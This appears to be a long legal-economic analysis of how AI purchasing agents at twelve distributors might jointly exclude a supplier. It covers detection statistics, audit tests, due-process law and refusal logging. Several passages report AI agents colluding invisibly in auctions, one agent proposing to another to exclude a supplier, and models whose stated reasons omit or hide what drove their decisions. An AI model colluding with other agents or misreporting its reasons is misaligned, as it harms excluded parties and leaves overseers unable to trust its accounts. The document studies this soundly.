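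The lack of a human purpose matters most in criminal cases. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a criminal conviction under the Sherman Act requires proof of intent, but that a civil claimant can rely on either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect. Nobody at the distributors is therefore likely to go to prison for an agreement that no person knew about, but the valve maker could still win damages by showing that customers paid more because of its exclusion. A court that cannot identify a purpose has to rely on effects, so it is more likely to apply the rule of reason.

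Courts could also infer the purpose of a refusal from what makes it stop, such as the end of the larger manufacturer's rebate or the repair of the supplier's web page. This is better evidence than a written explanation, but it shows only what the agents responded to, and a judge may hesitate to call that a purpose.

Purpose is easier to identify once a person finds out about the refusal. A manager who learns that the agents have agreed to keep a cheap valve off the market, and lets them continue because margins have improved, has a purpose in the ordinary human sense.

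## How an unnoticed exclusion can be detected

The law can deal only with a refusal that somebody has noticed, and this pattern is visible only to someone who compares all twelve distributors' logs. The valve maker can't tell whether its twelve unanswered offers are unusual, because it doesn't know how often the agents refuse suppliers. If each agent refuses 40% of suppliers at random, the chance of twelve refusals in a row is about one in 60,000. If each refuses 90%, the chance is 28%, so twelve refusals would not be surprising. A distributor knows its own agent's refusal rate but can't see the other eleven logs.

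A longer log of one agent's decisions would not necessarily reveal a collective exclusion. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, proved that bidding agents can be linked in a way that costs the seller money while each agent's own record looks exactly as it would under competition. A test of one such record, however long, flags it no more often than it would flag an honest bidder's. Comparing two bidders' records can reveal the link, and a single record contains a trace of it if the agents respond to a common signal that lasts from one round to the next. A distributor with only its own agent's log might therefore notice that the agent had suddenly dropped a group of suppliers, but not that its rivals' agents had done the same.

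### Counting the suppliers that everyone refuses

Someone with all twelve logs could count the suppliers that every agent refused and compare that count with an independence baseline, the number expected if each agent refused independently at its usual rate. Kim and colleagues used such a baseline for job applicants. If twelve agents each refuse 40% of 5,000 suppliers, the baseline is 5,000 × 0.4¹², or about 0.08. By this baseline, even one supplier refused by all twelve would be suspicious.

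But the calculation assumes that agents are equally likely to refuse every supplier. Suppose instead that 10% of suppliers are poor and that each agent refuses a poor supplier 90% of the time. To keep the average at 40%, each agent must refuse the other suppliers about 34.4% of the time. The expected number of total exclusions is then

500 × 0.9¹² + 4,500 × 0.344¹² ≈ 141.

That is about 1,700 times the first estimate, although the average refusal rate is the same and the agents still decide separately. Chance alone would typically move the number by about ten, so the count by itself is weak evidence, and a software fault that shut out five good suppliers would not stand out.

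Investigators can improve the baseline by allowing for differences between suppliers, but they can allow for too many. Jo and colleagues proved that for any pattern of agreement, some set of hidden characteristics would make the decisions look independent. They advise analysts to choose the baseline on theoretical grounds, not by what fits the data, and to check whether their conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. For valves, it seems fair to allow for price, delivery time and test results, but not for the layout of a web page, because allowing for layout would explain away the valve maker's exclusion.

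### A hiring vendor's records

The best real example comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, which the paper counts as rejections because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

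Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so that 4% is about 21 people. The researchers calculated a baseline from each position's rejection rate and found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than it predicted, however many positions they had applied to. As a rough guide, ten independent decisions at the average rejection rate would leave about 0.02% of applicants with no recommendation, or fewer than one of the 522.

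Pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for 330 days, which probably explains much of the excess. Someone who applied to ten positions in that time was scored by ten models on the same results. Also, 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. The study doesn't show that the rejections were mistaken, because the researchers had no separate measure of applicants' ability. Some of the 21 people may have been unsuited to all ten jobs, like the poor suppliers in the calculation above.

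Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The baseline fitted that experiment well. Among fictitious applicants with ten applications, 3.2% heard from no employer, compared with 6.4% expected by chance, and the differences across all numbers of applications were no larger than chance could produce. The researchers suggest that excess rejection may be distinctive to screening by one vendor. However, the economists designed their applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that lead independent employers to agree. Each "applicant" was also a set of similar applications, not one person's CV sent to several firms. The contrast is therefore only weak evidence that the shared vendor caused the excess.

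The models always gave the same score to the same input, so the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They chose 1,000 applicants at random, and pymetrics could score 939 of them on 495 models. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models, so no one was rejected by all of them. Because nobody applies for hundreds of jobs, the researchers then limited each person to positions that shared applicants with the ones that person had actually applied for. Under this limit, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

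### Screens from cartel investigations

Competition authorities look for cartels using screens, which are statistical tests that flag suspicious behaviour for investigation. One common screen adjusts for factors that should affect a firm's bid, such as its distance from a building site, and then checks whether the unexplained parts of two firms' bids are related. A similar screen for refusals would adjust for each supplier's price, delivery time and quality, and then check whether two distributors still tend to refuse the same suppliers.

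Such screens can miss even a well-organised cartel. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) tests this screen on road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino, who met every week from 1999 to 2005 to decide who would win each contract. The screen flagged only 17 of 103 pairs of firms. The cartel tended to give contracts to the firms with the lowest costs and had the others bid higher, so the bids looked competitive even though the cartel raised prices by an estimated 45% or more. A second test, of whether firms responded to costs in the same way, flagged 34 of the 103 pairs. It also flagged 14 of 26 pairs after the cartel had ended, which may have been false alarms.

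The road builders' written agreement also barred them from selling asphalt to outsiders, and twelve of them jointly controlled 60% to 80% of the local supply. A new road builder that tried to buy asphalt would probably have discovered this part of the scheme much sooner than an analyst studying the bids.

Honest firms can also look as if they are colluding. Xu and colleagues studied 77,684 bids by 39 bidders on Ethereum, a blockchain where specialised firms compete to assemble each new block of transactions. Many bidders with no known connection bid in very similar ways. To keep false alarms at 5%, a screen would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. More data did not lower the threshold, because the similarities were real, not a product of small samples. The most similar pairs included several in which one operator lawfully bid under two identities.

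In a separate simulated auction, Xu and colleagues found a leftover correlation of about 0.05 between two agents running on the same language model, and almost none between agents on different models. The correlation disappeared when the researchers made the models' replies more random. A screen sensitive enough to detect a shared model from such a small correlation would flag many innocent pairs in a market like Ethereum's.

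Xu and colleagues recommend counting the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to separate conspiracies from lawful links. That count would also correct the baseline for refusals. If the twelve agents ran on three models, and agents with the same model always agreed, each supplier would face only three independent decisions. The agents would then exclude 5,000 × 0.4³ = 320 suppliers from the whole market without any contact with each other.

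Software that learns from past cartels may do better than a single test. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) found that collusion changed the pattern of bids in similar ways in 12 of 13 markets, although firms outside the cartel made the collusion harder to detect. No one can yet train a similar detector on refusals by AI agents, because there are no confirmed cases. A screen also cannot separate the four causes of parallel refusal, because agents that read the same warning, copy one another, share a model or protect the same rebate will all tend to refuse the same suppliers.

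### When refusals begin and how they spread

Dates can help an investigator tell the causes apart. The investigator would need to know when each agent last accepted the valve maker, when it first refused, and what it could read at the time.

| Cause | Expected pattern | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Agents with access to a report of cheating stop buying soon after it appears, while the others continue | The same agents hear about a burst valve from another source |
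| Copying | Each agent stops after seeing another buyer stop, without new information about the valves | Agents check the supplier on different days and find the same fault |
| Shared judgement | Agents that share a model or database stop when it changes, or when the supplier's web page does | Distributors review their supplier lists on the same date |
| Profit | Agents stop when the rival's rebate begins and return when it ends | The rival changes its price on the same date |

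Suppose six of the twelve agents can read a shared record of suppliers' conduct and six cannot. In the month after someone reports the valve maker, five of the six readers stop buying from it, and so does one of the others. If access made no difference, the chance that at least five of the six agents that stopped would be readers is about 4% (37 in 924). This suggests that the report spread the refusal, but distributors that consult such records may be more cautious in general. The investigator should check whether the two groups treated suppliers alike before the report appeared. In a test market with an invented supplier, a researcher could avoid this problem by choosing at random which agents see the report.

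Timing works poorly for goods that distributors seldom buy. If an agent considers valves only twice a year, its first recorded refusal may come months after its cause. Simultaneous decisions are also ambiguous. Xu and colleagues treated bids that arrived together as a sign of shared equipment, and this assumption accounts for most of the difference between 0.50 and 0.81 in their results. They acknowledge that some of those bidders may have been genuine competitors.

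### Sending matched requests

The valve maker could run a paired test without seeing anyone's logs. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) describes how the economists ran one on 108 companies. They tried to submit four pairs of applications for each job, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. They assigned education and work history at random, then monitored phone numbers and email addresses for replies.

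The valve maker could similarly send each distributor's agent two offers of the same valve at the same price, one in its own name and one in the name of a new firm. Suppose seven agents accept the new firm's offer and refuse the valve maker's, and five refuse both. Only the seven agents that treated the offers differently provide evidence about the name. If the name made no difference, each would be equally likely to favour either offer, and the chance of all seven favouring the new firm would be 0.5⁷, or one in 128.

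That calculation holds only if the valve maker randomly varies which offer arrives first and how it words each one. The shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested preferred products in certain positions on the page, and if all twelve distributors used one model, such a preference could produce the same false result repeatedly. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers influence AI shoppers, balanced the positions of its products for this reason. It also varied prices to find the point at which an agent was equally likely to choose either product. The valve maker could lower its own price in steps to learn whether the agents had a mild preference against it or would refuse at any price.

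Smaller differences require many more requests. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two refusal rates, p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of requests of each type is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

If agents refuse 40% of offers from similar firms and 60% of the valve maker's, the valve maker needs about 95 offers of each type to detect the difference. If they refuse 50% of the valve maker's, it needs about 385 of each. The formula also works only if the answers are independent. Sending one agent the same offer 95 times reveals little more than sending it a few times, so the valve maker would have to offer a range of products and spread the offers across the twelve agents.

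A positive result would show that the name matters, but not why. An agent might avoid the valve maker's name because of an old report of cheating or because other buyers avoid it. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) similarly notes that hiring experiments cannot establish with certainty that prejudice caused a difference. The valve maker could test directly for misreading by changing only the format of its safety certificate. But it cannot test for profit or copying as causes in this way, because it cannot change the rival's rebate or what the agents know about other buyers.

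Agents may avoid an invented firm because it has no trading history, which would hide a bias against the valve maker. Distributors may also object to receiving offers that nobody intends to fulfil.

### Testing thousands of suppliers

If an authority ran a paired test for all 5,000 suppliers, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 250 false alarms even if agents had singled nobody out. If agents had singled out 20 suppliers and the test caught 16 of them, only about 6% of the alarms would be correct. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.001% per supplier. In the example with refusal rates of 40% and 60%, this raises the number of offers of each type needed per supplier from about 95 to about 332.

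Bommasani and colleagues used a milder correction, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. They flagged positions for which Black applicants had a significantly lower selection rate than the most successful group, by a margin that US regulators treat as a warning sign. The correction reduced the share of positions flagged from 17.6% to 10.6%. A single test on all the positions combined would have needed no correction, but it would have hidden the problem, because the overall difference between the groups was too small to count as a warning sign. An average over everything that distributors buy could similarly hide an exclusion that affects one kind of valve.

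Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, use the results for all employers to judge how much to trust the result for one. Suppose an employer receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two with white names. An employer that ignored race and called back two applicants would produce this pattern one time in six. But in one experiment the pattern was so common that Kline and Walters estimate at least 85% of the jobs with this pattern involved discrimination.

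By the study's main estimate, sending ten applications to each job would identify only 7% to 10% of discriminators but falsely accuse fewer than 0.2% of the others. Investigating every employer whose result would occur less than 1% of the time under equal treatment would produce many more accusations, most of them wrong. A short, reliable list is probably more useful to an authority with limited staff. Nobody has similar data on refusals by buying agents, so an authority would need a large first round of tests before it could interpret any single result like this.

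### Replaying a decision with one thing changed

In a replay, an investigator runs an agent again on stored or altered inputs. This requires the same version of the model, the same instructions and everything the agent read when it made the decision, so the valve maker could not do it without the distributor's help. In return, a replay can test for all four causes:

- For punishment, the investigator removes the report that the supplier cheated.
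- For copying, the investigator removes any sign that other buyers have refused the supplier.
- For a misread certificate, the investigator puts it into a form that the model can read.
- For profit, the investigator sets the rival's rebate to zero.

If the agent accepts the supplier after one of these changes and not after the others, the cause is fairly clear. But an agent may have two reasons that are each sufficient, and then the investigator has to remove both to see any change. Unlike the pymetrics models, language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the investigator has to repeat each version and compare refusal rates. Even a clear result doesn't establish that the distributors had an agreement.

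*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test. Seven models, mostly from 2025, decided on applications for jobs, loans and university places. Other models suggested features that might influence the decisions and rewrote each application in two versions, one emphasising the feature and one playing it down or removing it. The researchers then counted how often the decision changed in each direction, using between 766 and 2,500 applications per feature, and corrected for the number of features.

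Arcuschin and colleagues found, for instance, that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. They needed many applications because most of the effects they reported were between 2 and 6 points. A fault that makes an agent refuse the valve maker every time would show up in a few runs. False alarms are most likely to come from edits that change more than one thing. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the suggested features because the edited applications also differed in other ways.

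### Agents' stated reasons

The easiest test is to read the reasons the agents recorded. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered to the decision and correctly describes how they worked together. Models' written reasoning often does not meet this standard. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

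In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4% of the replies where religion had changed the decision. In one example, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one version of an application and as an acceptable risk in the other. A distributor's agent could similarly give a plausible objection to the valve maker's delivery times when the rebate had changed its decision. Searching the logs for suspicious words would also produce false alarms, because Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds only to call them irrelevant.

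Stated reasons are more useful as suggestions for what to test. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factor cited as decisive in a model's explanation and check whether the decision changes accordingly. If all twelve logs list a missing certificate as the reason, a distributor can supply the certificate in another form and run its agent again. If the agent still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

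Replays can also reveal reasons that a model does not state. Arcuschin and colleagues gave one model 40 biases and told it not to mention them in its reasoning, and their method found 34. It missed the other six because the software that checked the reasoning misclassified ordinary financial language as an open mention of the bias.

Finding no mention in a log of an understanding with other distributors is therefore weak evidence that none existed. Messages between agents are much better evidence. If one distributor's agent sends another a message proposing that neither should stock the cheap valve, that message is itself the proposal, whatever reasons the agent recorded for sending it.

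## Notice, reasons and a hearing for the excluded party

The valve maker would have much less to investigate if each distributor told it that an agent had refused its offer, explained why, and considered its reply. US lawyers call these steps procedural due process, and a government often has to follow them before it takes something from a person, but private buyers seldom have to follow any of them.

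### The parts of a fair procedure

In *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), the US federal appeals judge Friendly split due process into separate protections that an agency could grant or withhold. According to Ballotpedia, the list starts with an unbiased tribunal and notice of the proposed action, and also includes the rights to see the opposing evidence, cross-examine witnesses and have a lawyer.

An excluded supplier would most want notice, reasons, access to the evidence, a chance to answer, and an impartial reviewer. How many of these it needs depends on why it was excluded. If all twelve agents misread its safety certificate, a one-line reason ("no certificate found") would let it fix the problem the same day. If another buyer has falsely accused it of cheating, it needs to see the accusation to rebut it. If the distributors are protecting a rebate, their stated reasons may be untrue, and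 only a reviewer with access to their records could find that out.

The Supreme Court gave a test for choosing among these protections in 1976. George Eldridge received federal disability benefits. A state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and then wrote that he no longer seemed to be disabled. The letter gave reasons and invited him to send more information. Eldridge disputed the finding in writing, but the agency kept to it and the government told him that his payments would stop. He sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing with oral evidence first. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors for courts to weigh:

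1. what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much a further safeguard would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. Disability decisions rest mainly on doctors' written reports, so oral evidence would have prevented few mistakes. A claimant who won a later hearing would receive all the missed payments, although that could take more than a year. Eldridge had already received notice, reasons and a chance to answer, so the Court was deciding only whether to add one more safeguard. A wrongly excluded supplier is worse off than a claimant in one respect, because a buyer that takes it back does not pay for the orders it missed.

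Eldridge could rely on the US Constitution because a government had stopped his benefits. The Fifth Amendment binds the federal government and the Fourteenth binds the states, but neither restricts a private firm unless it is in effect acting for the government. The usual justification for exempting private firms is that a supplier turned away by one buyer can try another, whereas people have no other government to turn to. That justification is weak when all twelve distributors refuse. But even a government owes due process only to someone who loses liberty or property, and a supplier's hope of future orders does not count as property.

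A US agency that proposes to debar a supplier from federal contracts must notify it, give reasons and allow it 30 days to respond. Debarment normally lasts no more than three years, and anyone can look up the excluded firms on a public list. The procedure rests on the ideal that people whom a decision is about to harm have a right to know why and to respond. Yeazell (1986), in *Fair Hearing*, notes that this ideal has spread to many institutions that the Constitution does not bind.

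### Silver's telephone wires

The U.S. Supreme Court came close to requiring a hearing for the target of a private boycott in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Harold Silver was a securities dealer in Dallas who did not belong to the Exchange. He traded bonds and shares that had no central marketplace, so dealers had to keep calling one another to find the best price. Silver had private telephone wires to other firms, including ten members of the Exchange, and could reach them by flipping a switch.

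The Exchange's members needed its approval for such wires. It temporarily approved Silver's in the summer of 1958. In February 1959 it withdrew the approval without warning him and ordered its members to disconnect the wires. They were gone by early March. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials repeatedly told him that the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. One of his two firms soon closed and the other shrank.

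The members had no apparent objection to Silver. They had applied for the wires and remained willing to trade with him. They disconnected him because, when they joined the Exchange, they had promised to follow its orders.

Justice Goldberg, writing for the Court, reasoned in four steps:

1. The Exchange and its members had jointly withdrawn a service that Silver needed in order to compete. Ordinarily this would be a boycott and illegal per se.
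2. However, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to police their members, including their dealings with unreliable outsiders. A boycott could be justified if it was necessary for that purpose.
3. Keeping the charges from Silver and refusing to hear his reply did nothing to protect investors or promote fair dealing.
4. The Exchange therefore had no defence, whether or not it had good reasons for distrusting Silver.

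Goldberg gave several arguments for procedure. People are less likely to make accusations they can't support if they know the target will see them. The target's answer will often expose weaknesses in information from only one side. A hearing also leaves a record for a court to review.

The Exchange objected that its informants might face defamation suits. Goldberg replied that defamation law already gives informants some protection, and that the Exchange could hold the hearing in private. He added that hearings would not be a great burden, because the Exchange already held them for members accused of breaking its rules.

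Justice Stewart dissented, joined by Justice Harlan. He argued that under the majority's rule, a swindler whom the Exchange had cut off without a hearing could collect triple damages even if the Exchange could prove the fraud with certainty. Stewart thought that some cases might call for swift action before a hearing, and that Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) should decide what procedure exchanges must follow. He also thought antitrust law was not concerned with whether a boycott was arbitrary, since the Court had condemned the dressmakers' guild even though the guild had tribunals.

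The majority answered the swindler example by saying that nobody can reliably work out afterwards how a hearing would have ended. That is true of exchange officials but less true of software, because an investigator may be able to replay an agent's refusal with the supplier's reply added. A court could then award damages only to suppliers whose replies would probably have changed the agent's decision.

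*Silver* required the Exchange to use a fair procedure only because the Exchange was relying on the 1934 Act to excuse a boycott. Goldberg stressed that antitrust law itself did not require a hearing. He added that the case might have been different if the SEC could review the Exchange's individual decisions. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC that power and required exchanges to adopt fair procedures. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* later confirmed that a lack of procedure does not in itself make a boycott illegal.

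State law occasionally goes further. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), an insurer dropped an obstetrician from its list of preferred doctors. California's Supreme Court held that an insurer must follow a fair procedure when removing a doctor if it is so powerful that removal significantly impairs a competent doctor's ability to practise in the area. This test depends on the harm to the excluded person, so the doctor did not have to prove a conspiracy. But the valve maker would struggle to use it, because no distributor has that much power alone.

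### Rules that require reasons

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires many private companies to give notice when they turn someone down because of a consumer report, such as a credit history or background check. The company must identify the agency that supplied the report and tell the person how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. An employer must provide a copy before it acts on the report, so an applicant has some time to correct it. These rules work well against shared errors, since correcting the agency's file helps with every company that consults it.

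It is unclear how far the Act covers scores from hiring software. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, which sells such software, arguing that its scores are consumer reports.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers businesses as well as people. A lender that rejects a loan application must normally respond within 30 days and either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Businesses with revenue of more than $1 million generally have to ask for the reasons.

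In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may make such decisions if a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice extended these protections. In the first, a German lender had refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency whose score determines the decisions of many lenders therefore can't avoid Article 22 by arguing that the lenders made those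 decisions.

The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used the customer's data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

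Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects them. High-risk uses include hiring and assessing creditworthiness. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main high-risk rules until as late as December 2027. The proposed delay does not mention Article 86, but it covers the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, and the article is hard to apply without them.

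EU law gives some businesses a right to reasons too. Since July 2020, online marketplaces have had to explain why they restrict or suspend a business that sells to consumers through them, and to give 30 days' notice before closing its account, with exceptions such as repeated violations. Most marketplaces must also handle complaints. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing this regulation, although the duty to give reasons would remain in force for some years. The Digital Services Act requires sites that host other people's content to give reasons if they remove or demote it for breaking the law or the site's rules.

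### One vendor and a hundred rejections

None of these notices reveals the kind of exclusion at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, where many employers reject the same person and may all have used one vendor's software. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Lin's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* sets out his claim that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. His evidence that software was involved included a rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

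Workday was not the employer in any of these cases, so Mobley needed another legal basis for holding it responsible. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. But she found that it could plausibly be the employers' legal agent, because they had allegedly delegated advancing and rejecting applicants to it. On this theory, applicants can challenge one vendor's tool instead of suing a hundred employers separately.

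In May 2025 Lin let people with similar age discrimination claims join the case. She wrote that they were "alike in the central way that matters" because they all allegedly had to compete against Workday's biased recommendations (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2026). In 2026 she confirmed that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, according to HR Dive. In June she allowed claims under California law to proceed, partly because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

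Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by November, when Workday asked Lin to dissolve the group. To belong to it, a person must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. Workday also says it made none of the decisions, and each customer chooses whether to switch on the tools and how to configure them. Lin is due to hear arguments in March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

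The dispute over who belongs in the group shows why notice matters. Applicants could easily prove that a tool had scored them if employers had told them so at the time. Without notice, they depend on records held by Workday and its customers, and may not get all of them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 another judge in the case held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected and used the data.

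### Why twelve refusals may require no notice

The valve maker would probably get no help from any of these rules.

| Rule | Main obstacle for the valve maker |
|---|---|
| Constitutional due process | The distributors are private firms |
| *Silver* | The distributors are not relying on a legal duty to police suppliers |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | It covers reports about individuals, not companies |
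| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The valve maker is selling goods, not applying for credit |
| GDPR, Article 22 | It protects people, not companies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Choosing industrial suppliers is not a listed high-risk use |
| EU marketplace rules | The valve maker sells directly to distributors, not to consumers |
| Discrimination law, as in *Mobley* | The refusals have nothing to do with race, age or disability |

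Some of these obstacles disappear if the valve maker is a sole trader in the EU, whose personal data the GDPR protects, but a more basic one remains. Each distributor could argue that its refusal does not significantly affect the trader, who has eleven other possible customers to try. All twelve could truthfully make this argument about their own refusals, even though together they would leave the trader with no customers.

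The excluded party may also find it hard to identify a decision. A lender has an application on file and has to answer it, but a buying agent that works down a list of 5,000 suppliers and stops after finding ten good ones has not considered the rest, and its log may not mention them.

The SCHUFA judgment is the best model for closing this gap, because it places the duty on the organisation that makes the shared judgement. If twelve distributors follow one company's risk scores, that company can see how many buyers its low score affects, while each distributor sees only its own refusal. The same reasoning would apply to whoever keeps a common list, such as the card network's file of terminated merchants. This model would not help if twelve agents reached the same conclusion independently or copied one another, because no single organisation would have made the judgement.

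### Objections to a duty to explain

A buyer with a duty to explain could still refuse to deal, but many people would say that a firm's freedom to choose its trading partners includes refusing without giving a reason. Giving a reason also exposes the buyer to challenge, because the supplier can dispute it, complain about it publicly or use it in court. Buyers would learn to protect themselves with phrases such as "not the best fit", which tell the supplier almost nothing. The law requires lenders to give specific reasons, and someone has to enforce that requirement.

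Scale is a more practical difficulty. If each of the twelve distributors refuses 40% of 5,000 suppliers, they make 24,000 refusals in total. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 12,000 hours, which is more than six people work in a year. Sending reasons automatically would take very little effort, and some purchasing agents already send feedback to losing bidders. If suppliers then asked for a review of 5% of the refusals, the reviews would take 600 hours. Lenders also reject applicants in large numbers, and they have given reasons for decades.

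Explanations that take little effort to produce may be wrong, however, because agents' stated reasons can leave out what changed their decisions. A distributor that forwards its agent's account could mislead a supplier without meaning to. The approach in the Dun & Bradstreet case is safer because the distributor can check its explanation. If it tells the valve maker that a certificate in another format would have changed the result, it can test this by running the agent again with that format.

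Good explanations would also help fraudsters. A seller of counterfeit valves who learns that an agent recognised its address can move, and one who learns that its test report looked forged can produce a better forgery. Lawmakers already take this risk into account. US law bars banks from telling customers about suspicious activity reports filed on them, and the Digital Services Act does not require reasons for removing deceptive commercial content sent in bulk.

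Most refused suppliers are not suspected of fraud, and telling one that its delivery times are too long doesn't help counterfeiters avoid detection. When a buyer does suspect fraud, it could refuse the supplier at once, disclose only the general ground and let an independent reviewer see the details. The reviewer could then correct a false accusation without revealing how the buyer detects fakes. This would be a poor substitute for a full hearing, since a supplier can't easily answer an accusation whose details it hasn't seen.

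### When the valve maker should get notice

The *Mathews* factors can also guide private buyers, even though no court would apply them to the twelve distributors. Suppose a distributor's business is worth $5,000 in profit to the valve maker, a human review costs $500, and 2% of reviews find and correct a mistake that lost the valve maker the order. Reviewing one distributor's refusal is then worth $100 on average to the valve maker, which is less than the review costs.

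If all twelve refuse because of the same mistake and one correction would win them all back, a single review is worth $1,200 on average. Twelve separate reviews would be worth the same total but cost $6,000. No distributor has a reason to pay for a review, although one review in the right place could be worthwhile. The supplier's gain overstates the benefit to the market, because some of it comes from orders that a rival would otherwise have filled. Distributors would also gain if the valve maker turned out to be the better supplier.

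These figures are invented, but they suggest dividing the work. If a supplier asks why it was refused, each distributor could name the requirement the supplier failed to meet. This takes little effort, and the distributor does not need to know what the other eleven did. A developer, scoring company or keeper of a shared list should do more, because its mistake can affect the whole market. It could notify a supplier when listing it or giving it a failing score, show it the main evidence, and have someone who did not make the original judgement consider the supplier's reply.

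The valve maker whose certificate was misread has the strongest case for notice. It has lost its whole market, the fault is easy to correct, and explaining it endangers nobody. A supplier accused of cheating also has a great deal to lose, and it needs to see the report as well as the reason. If it has shipped dangerous valves, buyers should be able to stop ordering at once and hear its side afterwards.

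If the agents copied one another, a truthful reason would be "other buyers do not use this firm". The valve maker could not disprove that, but it could ask whether anyone had found fault with its valves. A distributor that had to write down that reason might notice how little it knew about the firm.

Notice would help least against distributors that are protecting a rebate, because they do not want to correct the refusal. The valve maker would need an independent reviewer who could read the rebate contracts and rerun the agents without the rebates.

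## What an audit of agents' refusals would contain

Most tests that could explain the valve maker's exclusion need records that the twelve distributors may never have kept. An audit therefore has to start before anyone complains, with a rule about what each buying agent records when it rejects a supplier. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no supervisory text that prescribes a format for agents' records, and no published design appears to cover refusals to deal. Work on trading agents, pricing software and agent security supplies many parts of such a design, and the rest has to be inferred.

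### The refusal record

A refusal produces no order, invoice or payment, so an auditor can find it only if the agent's software recorded it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log the plans an agent rejected and how the information it looked up influenced its decisions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* lists what a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trade. The table adapts both to the valve maker.

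| Field | Example entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, and how the agent found it | Valve maker, 14th result in a directory search | Inference |
| Outcome, and the stage reached | Refused after the agent opened the page, before it compared prices | Inference |
| Reason | "No safety certificate found" | *AI Agent Observability in Finance* |
| Model version, settings and instructions | The versions in force that day | *AI Agent Observability in Finance* |
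| What the agent read | A dated copy of the supplier's page | *AI Agent Observability in Finance* |
| Outside reports and lists | None, or the source and date of each | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* for the influence of such material; the source and date are inference |
| Human decisions | Nobody reviewed the refusal | *AI Agent Observability in Finance* |

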